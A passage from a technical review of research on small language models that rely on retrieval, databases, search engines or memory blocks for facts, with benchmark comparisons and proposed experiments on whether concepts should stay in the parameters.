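Retrieval can give a model new information or restore its access to information from its training. To separate these effects, Singh and colleagues compared retrieval from new text with retrieval from the models' own training text. For models with 728 million to 3 billion parameters, retrieving training text gave 72 to 92 percent of the gain that new text gave. The advantage of new text was largest in lightly trained models and usually approached zero as training continued.

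*NanoKnow* likewise found large gains from excerpts of the training text. Developers therefore don't need to set aside unseen text to make retrieval useful. A model can learn language and concepts from the same pages in training that it later uses to look up facts.

The experiment can't show whether the models had never stored the facts or just couldn't recall them. Some of the gain may also come from relevant vocabulary in the passages rather than from the answers.

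The training also used far fewer tokens per parameter than that of current small models such as LFM3-1.7B. The 3-billion-parameter model was trained on at most 25 tokens per parameter, so applying the formula to current models would mean extrapolating far beyond that range.

### Higher probability without more correct answers

Small models gained more in the probability they gave to the right answer, but not in accuracy. When Singh and colleagues fitted the same formula to the error rate on six multiple-choice tests, both δ and ζ were negative on all six, which means accuracy improved more in larger and more heavily trained models.

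The two results are compatible because a passage can make several answers more likely at once. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 percent and a wrong one 0.2 percent. After it reads a passage, the probabilities rise to 0.8 and 1.6 percent. The penalty on the right answer falls by 3 bits, but the model still picks the wrong one.

A larger model might initially assign 20 percent probability to the right answer and 25 percent to the wrong one. Suppose a passage raises the right answer to 30 percent and leaves the wrong one unchanged. The model had less room to reduce its penalty, which falls by only about 0.6 bits, but with the passage it now picks the right answer over the wrong one.

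An intermediate measure supports this explanation. Singh and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the available options to add up to 1, then scored how close these came to the right choice. On five of the six tests, this measure showed the same pattern as accuracy. The change therefore appears once the right answer has to compete with the other options, before the model makes its final choice.

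The experiment doesn't show why larger models are better at this comparison. A passage about drugs may lead a small model to make every drug name more likely, while a larger one may pick out the drug that fits the question. Understanding how the terms relate could help with this, but so could better general reading skills.

Accuracy matters more to a user than probability. On Natural Questions and SimpleQA, where models have to produce an answer unaided, exact-match accuracy changed too little to fit an accuracy formula. *OKBench* shows that models with more training on following instructions can do much better with a good passage.

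### An experiment on conceptual familiarity

None of these results isolates the effect of learning concepts, because models that have learned more concepts have usually also learned more facts and had more training in reading comprehension. To separate these effects, researchers could train four models of the same size on almost the same text. The first would also receive explanations of how enzymes break down drugs and how one drug can block the removal of another. The second would receive lists of interacting drugs without the explanations. The third would receive both, and the fourth neutral text of the same length.

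The researchers would then test all four models on leaflets for invented drugs, so that no model could answer from memory. Some questions would be about a detail stated in a leaflet, such as which enzyme breaks down a drug. Others would require combining two leaflets to work out whether one drug causes another to build up. The researchers would also ask about an unrelated subject to check whether the models read equally well in general.

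If knowing concepts helps a model use retrieved text, the model that learned the explanations should do better than the one that learned the lists, mainly on questions that require combining information from several leaflets. The researchers could add an explanation of enzyme inhibition to every model's input. If this closed the gap, a model could look up the concept along with the facts. Otherwise, it would need the concept in its parameters.

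A further test could have the models do the search themselves and measure whether they check for an interaction. Giving them the right leaflets skips this step, which may depend most on concepts.

It would also help to measure familiarity separately from recall. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) showed that a simple measurement of a model's internal activity can distinguish real people and things from invented ones before the model answers. However, this only measures whether a name is familiar, which is less than being familiar with the concept behind it.

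### Real and invented names

The closest test of whether prior knowledge helps reading replaces familiar names with invented ones. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote twelve questions about each. They then made ten versions of every text with invented names, dates and numbers. Rules kept the texts coherent, so that dates stayed in order and parts still added up to their totals.

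All nine models did worse on the invented versions. For the three with 7 or 8 billion parameters, overall accuracy fell from 81 to 76 percent, from 69 to 66 and from 78 to 77. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names, every model lost between 6.5 and 8.1 percentage points. The losses were generally largest on questions that required inference other than calculating with numbers or dates.

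Only 1 to 3 percent of the models' wrong answers to the invented reasoning questions matched the answer from the original article. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that simply copying from memory isn't the main problem. Partial recall may still have helped on the real versions. A model that misreads a passage about the Apollo programme may recall the right date anyway, which it can't do when the name is invented.

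The results for questions with unchanging answers fit this explanation. Replacing the names around those answers caused a statistically significant drop in accuracy in only three of the nine models. If familiar names made the whole passage easier to read, accuracy should have dropped on these questions too, although they may have been easier for other reasons.

*MemoReason* tests knowledge of particular people, places and events more than knowledge of concepts. A model reading about an invented space programme can still use what it knows about rockets and crews. The fairly small losses suggest that a model can understand text about unfamiliar things reasonably well if it knows what kind of things they are.

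In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) went further by replacing most names in the training text with labels such as "PERSON184". They trained pairs of models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, one on the labelled text and one on ordinary text, then trained both further on each test.

With 1.7 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the model trained on labels answered 2 percent of SQuAD questions without a passage, while the ordinary model answered 28 percent. With the passage, it scored 57 percent and the ordinary model scored 50 percent. The model trained on labels therefore did not need to have memorized facts about particular people and places to answer questions about them from a passage.

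The labels still identified each name as a person, a place or another kind of thing, so they preserved part of the familiarity that a model needs if the argument for concepts is right. They may also have made the task easier, because the model could copy one label instead of a long name. Cohen and colleagues removed facts about names but left most general concepts in place, so their result is stronger evidence for giving up facts than for storing extra concepts.

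### A model without the concepts

*LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) removed the concepts themselves from the training data. It trained models with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters on text filtered to match the American elementary school curriculum, and a second set of models on unfiltered text. The 5-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered text could explain gravity as "the force that pulls everything down", but described Schrödinger's cat as a cat with two faces.

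The researchers gave this model worked examples of mathematics problems or explanations of how to solve them. The examples slightly improved its scores on elementary school problems but not on more advanced ones. The explanations had no effect on its scores for either type of problem. The model apparently couldn't make up for missing concepts by reading about them, which suggests that it matters which concepts a model has in its parameters.

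However, the model may have been bad at learning from any explanation. It had seen only 88 billion tokens of training text, and explanations didn't help even with familiar material. The tests also measured mathematical skills, which require more than knowing what terms mean. Li and colleagues didn't test retrieval, but they propose it as future work.

Their smallest models, with 0.6 billion parameters, also give some support to the idea of saving capacity. The one trained on school material did better on elementary mathematics than the one trained on unfiltered text. The researchers suggest that advanced material had taken up some of the second model's capacity. The advantage disappeared in larger models.

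*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) gives further evidence, though it is indirect because the models learned the new material during training instead of reading it when they answered. Teaching a model the prerequisites of a subject improved its ability to draw inferences from new material more than teaching it loosely related background did, while the background helped more with plain factual questions. We would expect this pattern if concepts mainly help a model combine facts.

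Even when a text defines its terms, a small model may need practice to use the definitions. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) tested whether small models could apply a definition they had just read. SmolLM2 models tended to copy the nearest ending from the text instead of giving the answer the definition required. Training the 1.7-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens of ordinary passages that define and use terms didn't correct this, but a training mixture with 3 percent artificial exercises quickly did. A model that fails to use a leaflet about warfarin may therefore need practice in applying what it reads, even if it already knows how enzymes work.

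## Training small models to leave facts to an outside store

A small model can also learn to rely on looked-up text during pretraining, rather than being given it only when answering questions. Singh and colleagues trace this idea to three systems from 2020 to 2022. REALM trained a search component together with a model that filled in blanked-out words. RETRO drew on a very large collection of text and matched models with more parameters. Atlas learned new tasks from a few examples, and its developers could update its text collection without retraining the model. But all three still stored facts in their parameters too. Since 2025, researchers have changed the training so that facts are stored elsewhere, either in a human-readable database or in a separate set of parameters.

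### Replacing a fact with a lookup

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained models to ask a database for facts about named people, places and things. They call these Limited Memory Language Models and released the first version of the work in 2025. The training text was about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. A sentence such as "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" goes through four steps:

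1. A labelling model inserts a lookup before the date, giving the entity, the relation and the value. The text becomes "Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, birth date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769", so the date now appears twice.
2. Software copies the contents of the brackets into a database.
3. The small model trains on the expanded text, but the date inside the brackets doesn't count towards its penalty.
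4. When the finished model answers a question, it writes "Napoleon was born on", opens a lookup and names the entity and the relation. Software finds the closest database entry and inserts its value, and the model continues from there.

The penalty in the third step is

−Σ mₜ log₂ p(xₜ | all earlier tokens),

where mₜ is 0 for the returned value and 1 for almost everything else. The model therefore has to learn when to open a lookup and what to ask for. It also has to predict the second copy of the date, but by then the date is in its input and it only needs to copy it. Applied to the small-town museum, this removes the 9-bit penalty on the founding year, so storing the year in the parameters no longer helps the model.

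GPT-4o labelled a small sample of the text. Zhao and colleagues discarded the worst tenth of the sample's lookups, some of which were bad because GPT-4o could see the whole passage and wrote queries that nobody could have thought of from the preceding words. They then trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the remaining sample to label the rest of the text. The finished database has 54.6 million entries about 9.5 million entities.

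### Small models with a database and large ones without

The table compares a Limited Memory model with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text, and with two much larger models. FactScore breaks a generated biography into single claims and gives the percentage that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, the model fills in the missing word in a factual sentence. The PopQA questions are about rarely viewed subjects.

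| Model | Parameters | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 382 million | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
| Limited Memory | 382 million | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| Limited Memory, database off | 382 million | 12.8 | 38.5 | – |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 40.3 | 67.3 | 29.4 |

With its database, the small model nearly matches Llama 2 on the first two tests and easily beats both large models on rare subjects. But the large models answered from memory, so the comparison shows only that a database can replace a lot of stored knowledge. It is fairer to compare against a small model with ordinary retrieval. OpenAI's 355-million-parameter GPT-2, given four Wikipedia passages, scored 20.1, 75.8 and 37.5 on the three tests, while a Limited Memory model of the same size scored 23.9, 58.7 and 52.0. Neither method is clearly better, and the two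 models were also trained on different text.

With the database turned off, the model has to answer from its parameters alone, and its T-REx score falls to 38.5, almost three quarters of the ordinary model's score. Some of these answers are easy to guess. For example, one sentence begins "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian" and needs an occupation.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether it was worth moving every labelled fact out of the model. They ranked the facts by how much a lookup reduced the penalty compared with an ordinary model, then moved only those at the top. For a 176-million-parameter model, moving the top half of the facts raised FactScore from 10.1 to 26.1, and moving all of them raised it to 30.6. Most of the benefit therefore came from the facts that are hardest for an ordinary model to learn, which is consistent with the knapsack argument.

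On five tests of language understanding, the 382-million-parameter Limited Memory model averaged 37.8 percent and the ordinary model 37.7 percent. Guessing would score 30.7 percent, so neither model had much skill for the change in training to damage. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the models' small size limits what the tests can show.

A different experiment gives better evidence that these models can combine facts. After further training on questions that need several lookups in a row, the 382-million-parameter model answered 69.6 percent of new questions correctly when the researchers had changed some facts in the database. The next-best method, applied to a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 61.8 percent. The test came with its own database, so no facts were missing.

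Lookups also increased the computation needed for training to 1.7 times that of ordinary training, and the finished model took 2.2 times as long per token. On a phone, storing the search index could be a bigger problem than storing the facts. At about 50 bytes each, 54.6 million entries take 2.7 GB. The search program represents each entry as a list of 384 numbers, and at 16 bits per number these lists take another 42 GB unless the developers compress them.

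### More flexible queries

Some facts don't fit a format of entity, relation and value. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the database hold any short stretch of text. The model emits a marker where a fact belongs, and the model's internal numbers at that point serve as the query instead of words.

To make these numbers useful for searching, a second model writes a question for every fact in the training text, such as "When was Napoleon born?". Let fᵢ be the small model's internal numbers just before fact i, and qᵢ its numbers after reading the matching question. Training reduces

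−log [exp(fᵢ·qᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp(fᵢ·qₖ/τ)],

where the sum covers all the questions in the current batch and τ is a constant. The loss is low when fᵢ points in the same direction as its own question and away from the others. Two passages that need the same fact should then produce similar queries, even if their wording differs.

On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a 360-million-parameter model of this kind scored 36.9 percent, compared with 18.6 percent for an ordinary model trained on the same web text. On a version of SimpleQA, it scored 21.7 percent, compared with 1.3 percent for the ordinary model. Its SimpleQA score is about the same as GPT-4o mini's and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's when those models answer from memory. With its database turned off, the small model's score fell to 0.5 percent, so nearly all of the facts it used came from the database.

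Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Search From the Start*, replaced the database with a search engine. They inserted search queries and results into ordinary training text but did not penalize the models for mispredicting the results. Their models had 360 million to 3.3 billion parameters. On tests of factual knowledge, their 1.4-billion-parameter model matched or beat an ordinary 3.3-billion-parameter model, even though the larger model could also use search results.

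Developers normally teach a model to search only after pretraining. When Ponkshe and colleagues did this with the ordinary models, using many examples of searches, the models only partly caught up with those that had practiced searching during pretraining. The remaining gap was largest for the smallest models. At 3.3 billion parameters, the ordinary model did better than the one with early practice when both received the same queries, so early practice may matter less as models grow.

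Training on imperfect search results was useful. One 360-million-parameter model was trained on evidence that always contained the missing fact. It relied heavily on that evidence, but with a real search engine it answered only 9.7 percent of single-fact questions, compared with 12.2 percent for the model trained on real search results.

Greater trust in search results can also do harm when the results are wrong. Ponkshe and colleagues gave their models altered evidence, such as a text that put Albert Einstein's birth in 1889 instead of 1879. The models trained to search shifted further towards the false date than ordinary models did. The same trust helps when a search finds newer information than the training text contained.

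### Deciding which words to hand over

In all these designs, a language model marks the facts beforehand, whether or not the small model could have learned them. *LaCy* (Ujváry, Béthune and colleagues, 2026) uses the small model's errors to help decide when a larger model should take over. The small model learns to emit a "call" token at those points. The larger model then supplies the next word or part of a word, and the small model continues.

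The simplest rule, calling wherever the penalty is high, would waste calls on harmless differences in wording, because the penalty only measures how well the model predicted the exact word in the training text. If the text says that Mozart was born in Salzburg and the model predicts "Vienna", the penalty is high and the model's sentence would be false. Another text says that Entre Campos Station "is part of the metro system in Lisbon", but the model predicts "Lisbon" after "the". The penalty may be just as high, although "part of the Lisbon metro system" would be true.

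Ujváry and colleagues checked how common this is on about 44,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. At each position, a 1.3-billion-parameter model predicted the next token, and they used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether the prediction kept the text true and preserved its meaning. When the penalty was high, predictions were often still acceptable for ordinary words, but less often for names, dates and other facts.

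LaCy separates the two with spaCy, a program that analyses grammar and recognizes names and dates. With some added rules, spaCy marked 25 percent of tokens as factual. LaCy trains the model to call for help on the 60 percent of these with the highest penalties, or 15 percent of all tokens. The model doesn't call for help on facts it can predict, such as the word "Party" after "politician for the Moderate". Labelling a billion tokens this way takes 152 hours on one ordinary processor core, while labelling them with a language model takes 233 hours on a data-centre graphics chip.

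Ujváry and colleagues then had 334-million-parameter models write biographies with help from Llama 3.2 1B. They compared LaCy with an ordinary model, a model that called Llama whenever its confidence was low, and two models trained on other labels. One used facts marked by a language model, and the other used Rho-1, which compares the small model's penalty with a reference model's.

| Method | FactScore |
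|---|---|
| No calls | 15.9 |
| Calls when confidence is low | 19.4 |
| Language-model labels and Rho-1 | 21.0 and 21.6 |
| LaCy | 22.7 |

LaCy beats the next-best method by only about one point. The helper scores 34.2 when it writes the whole biography alone, so nobody would use this pair of models in practice. The experiment is still a useful test of where to call the helper, because every method could hand over the same share of tokens, 22 percent. For the same reason, it can't show whether a model would choose a sensible number of calls by itself.

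LaCy reduced how much the model memorized. With calls disabled, it answered 11.3 percent of factual questions correctly, compared with 18.5 percent for the ordinary model. But the freed capacity brought no clear benefit elsewhere. The average score on language understanding was 39.9 percent, compared with 39.6 percent for the ordinary model and 33.3 percent for guessing. This slightly weakens the idea that a model with fewer facts will be better at other things, although models this small may be unable to show a difference on these tests.

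The parser can also miss facts that depend on an ordinary verb rather than a name or a date. In the false sentence "warfarin speeds up clotting", the mistake is the verb. LaCy would probably not train a model to call there, even if the model was very unsure whether to write "speeds up" or "slows".

### Memory blocks for related texts

Facts can also stay in parameters that the model loads only when it needs them. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) combines a small "anchor" model, which is always active, with a large bank of memory blocks. This work from Apple is aimed at devices with plenty of storage but little fast memory.

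A program first sorts 3.2 billion web documents by topic into 16 groups, then splits each group into 16 smaller ones, and so on. Each group has its own block of parameters. When a question arrives, the program finds the best-fitting group at each level and adds their blocks to the anchor model. The program doesn't name its groups, but a question about the museum might bring in one block for history, a smaller one for local history and an even smaller one for museums. A 160-million-parameter anchor loads 18 million parameters from a bank of 4.6 billion.

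This arrangement protects rare facts from the overwriting that Huang and colleagues found in small models, because training changes a block only when the text belongs to that block's group. At the third level, that is on average one text in 4,096.

Pouransari and colleagues measured what the blocks add by comparing them with a generic block of the same size that the model used for every text. They divided their tests into "specific knowledge", which includes trivia and science questions, and "common knowledge", which includes reading a passage and working out what a pronoun refers to.

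| Anchor model | Specific, generic block | Specific, fetched blocks | Common, generic block | Common, fetched blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 35.7 | 40.3 | 47.9 | 48.7 |
| 410 million | 41.8 | 45.9 | 55.5 | 56.1 |
| 1.4 billion | 51.3 | 54.9 | 64.4 | 64.5 |

Fetching the right blocks adds about 4 points on specific knowledge and less than 1 on common knowledge, so the blocks mostly hold specialized information. The gain is much larger for some rare facts, such as the atomic numbers of the least-mentioned chemical elements, where the 1.4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 17 to 83 percent. None of the tests requires long chains of reasoning, and Pouransari and colleagues leave improvements in reasoning to future work.

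The memory blocks also did better than ordinary retrieval. The 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 46.9 percent on specific knowledge without help, 49.2 with Wikipedia passages and 52.4 with memory blocks. But the version with blocks had trained for longer, and none of the models had learned to follow instructions, which would probably have helped them use the passages. The 410-million-parameter model did best with passages and blocks combined.

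### A lookup table for short phrases

DeepSeek's Engram stores information about short phrases in a large table inside the model. Cheng, Tian and colleagues designed it because ordinary models use several layers of computation to work out what a name refers to (*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, 2026). In one earlier study, a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales" first represented Wales as a country, then represented a royal title, and didn't represent Diana herself until the sixth layer.

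At each position, Engram takes the last two and the last three tokens and uses a fixed formula to turn each group into row numbers in the table. The rows contain parameters that the model learned in training. Because the formula can send different phrases to the same row, and a phrase can have several meanings, a gate decides how much of the result to use. Leaving out a scaling step, its value is

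α = σ(h·k / √d),

where h represents what the model has worked out from the context, k comes from the table, d is the length of both lists and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the rows for "Milky Way" describe the galaxy, the gate should stay nearly closed in a text about chocolate bars.

Cheng and colleagues compared two mixture-of-experts models, each with 26.7 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion were active for any token. In one, they replaced some of the experts with a table of 5.7 billion parameters. Both models trained on the same 262 billion tokens.

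| Test | Mainly measures | Without table | With table |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Facts about rare subjects | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA | Facts | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 37.8 | 40.8 |

Surprisingly, the table improved reasoning more than factual recall. Cheng and colleagues argue that the table frees the early layers from recognizing phrases, which leaves more layers for everything else. Their measurements support this, since the fifth layer of the model with the table most resembled roughly the twelfth layer of the model without it.

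Turning the table off in the finished model cut its TriviaQA score to 29 percent of the original, but the model kept 81 to 93 percent of its reading comprehension scores. This suggests that recall depends heavily on the table, but not that the table contains the facts. The rest of the model was trained with the table's output, so removing it could also break the recall of facts stored elsewhere. The table's keys are two or three tokens long, which is too short to specify most questions about a particular museum's founding year. The gate opened most at the end of names and set phrases such as "Alexander the Great", so the table probably helps the model recognize what a name refers to, while other parameters supply many of the details.

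These models are much bigger than this report's limit for small ones, but the method could suit small models too. A 100-billion-parameter table in a server's ordinary memory slowed models with 4 and 8 billion parameters by less than 3 percent. The row numbers depend only on the text, so software can fetch the rows before the model needs them. Nobody has shown that this works as well from a phone's flash storage.

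### Control over what leaves the model

The designs differ in who decides which facts to move and in how easily someone can change a fact afterwards.

| Design | What stays in the main weights | What decides which facts move out | How to change a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Memory | Language, querying and some guessable facts | A labelling model, before training | Edit a database entry |
| Search From the Start | Language, querying and some facts | A labelling model, before training | Search a newer source |
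| LaCy | Ordinary words and easy facts | A parser and the model's penalty | Update the helper |
| Hierarchical memories | What texts on many topics share | Training, within fixed topic groups | Retrain or remove a block |
| Engram | Reading and combining information | Training | Retrain |

Facts are much easier to change when they are stored in a readable database. In a test with invented authors, Zhao and colleagues deleted the database entries for some of them. A statistical test then could not distinguish the model's answers about those authors from the answers of a model that had never learned about them. Removing a memory block is much less precise because it affects everything in that topic group. In Engram, different phrases can share rows of unlabelled numbers, so there is no single entry to correct.

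*KARLA* (2026) has a model answer from a database that the user supplies. This suits a company that already has a reliable database and may not want one extracted from training text.

### Missed calls, wrong queries and missing entries

The published scores are weak evidence of whether these models look things up at the right time, because the researchers often helped with that decision. On T-REx, Zhao and colleagues forced a lookup where the answer belonged, and for biographies they made lookups more likely. Ponkshe and colleagues started every answer with a search, and the LaCy experiment fixed the share of tokens that a model could hand over. On a phone, the model would have to decide when to look something up without this help, even for questions like the one about a yeast infection, where the user doesn't mention that warfarin matters.

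Feldman and colleagues measured how much a model's scores drop when it decides for itself whether to look up a fact. Forcing a lookup before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points, so the model had been missing some useful lookups. Still, most of its errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong entry rather than from missing a lookup, and it rarely misused a correct fact once it had one.

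Zhao and colleagues inspected 50 lookups by hand and found that 64 percent matched the right entry exactly. In 18 percent, the sentence gave too little context for a good query, and in 10 percent the database had no suitable entry. The remaining queries were ambiguous or matched several entries. The database returns "unknown" if no entry is similar enough to the query, but the researchers had not trained the model to handle that reply.

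A model can still write something plausible when the database returns a wrong result. In a biography of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura, a Limited Memory model queried the database for the manager who had made him a regular player. The database returned "Japan national team" instead of a person's name, and the model wrote "Shinji Ono". A reader will notice the problem only if the lookup is visible.

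Memory blocks and Engram avoid missed calls because they fetch something for every text. But they can still fetch the wrong thing or lack the fact, and they don't indicate when this happens. Pouransari and colleagues found that, on average, the model performed at least as well with blocks from the wrong topic group as it did without any memory. But when they cut off access to the best-matching sixteenth of the bank, the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70 to 20 percent.

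### Whether the concepts stay in the model

None of these designs was built to keep concepts in the model while moving facts out, and Limited Memory models sometimes move both out. In the sentence "Kermia albicaudata is a species of sea snail", the labelling model turns "sea snail" into a database value, so the small model is supposed to look up even what kind of thing the name refers to.

The biography of Ko Itakura suggests that the model may keep some of this knowledge anyway. The first lookup was for his playing position, before the text had mentioned football. An ordinary model of the same size described him as a music album. The Limited Memory model had probably learned to associate his name with football from the unlabelled text around it. This is only one example, but Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that a model needs some factual knowledge to write good queries.

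General concepts such as enzyme inhibition are more likely to stay in the model, because they don't fit neatly into a database entry and often contain no names or dates. Limited Memory and LaCy therefore keep most explanations of them in the training text. But neither set of experiments tested whether the models handled such concepts better, or even as well, when trained to leave facts to an outside store. Scores on the language tests were too close to chance to settle the question.

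Hierarchical memories provide slightly better evidence that moving rare knowledge out can free space for common knowledge. An ordinary 410-million-parameter model scored 53.2 percent on the common-knowledge tests, while a model trained with the memory bank on the same total amount of text scored 55.5 percent, even when limited to the generic block. That block added 50 million parameters, which may explain part of the gain. The method also separates common from rare material rather than concepts from facts. Texts about medicines might share a block that holds both the idea of enzyme inhibition and the list of drugs it affects.

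Engram may support familiarity with names more directly, since its table seems to help the model recognize them. In the earlier estimate, names took up most of the space a model needs to be familiar with a million entities. If a table in slower memory can hold the names, a small model could recognize many things and still keep its main parameters free. Cheng and colleagues did not test how well their model understood the concepts behind the names.

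A more direct test would change the labels in the Limited Memory method. One model would look up everything, as now. Another would look up exact values such as dates and places but learn from its training text what kind of thing each subject is, for example that Kermia albicaudata is a sea snail. If the second model wrote better queries and used the results better, this would support keeping concepts in the parameters. Zhao and colleagues varied the share of facts they moved out, but they chose them by difficulty, not by whether they described a thing's kind or its details.
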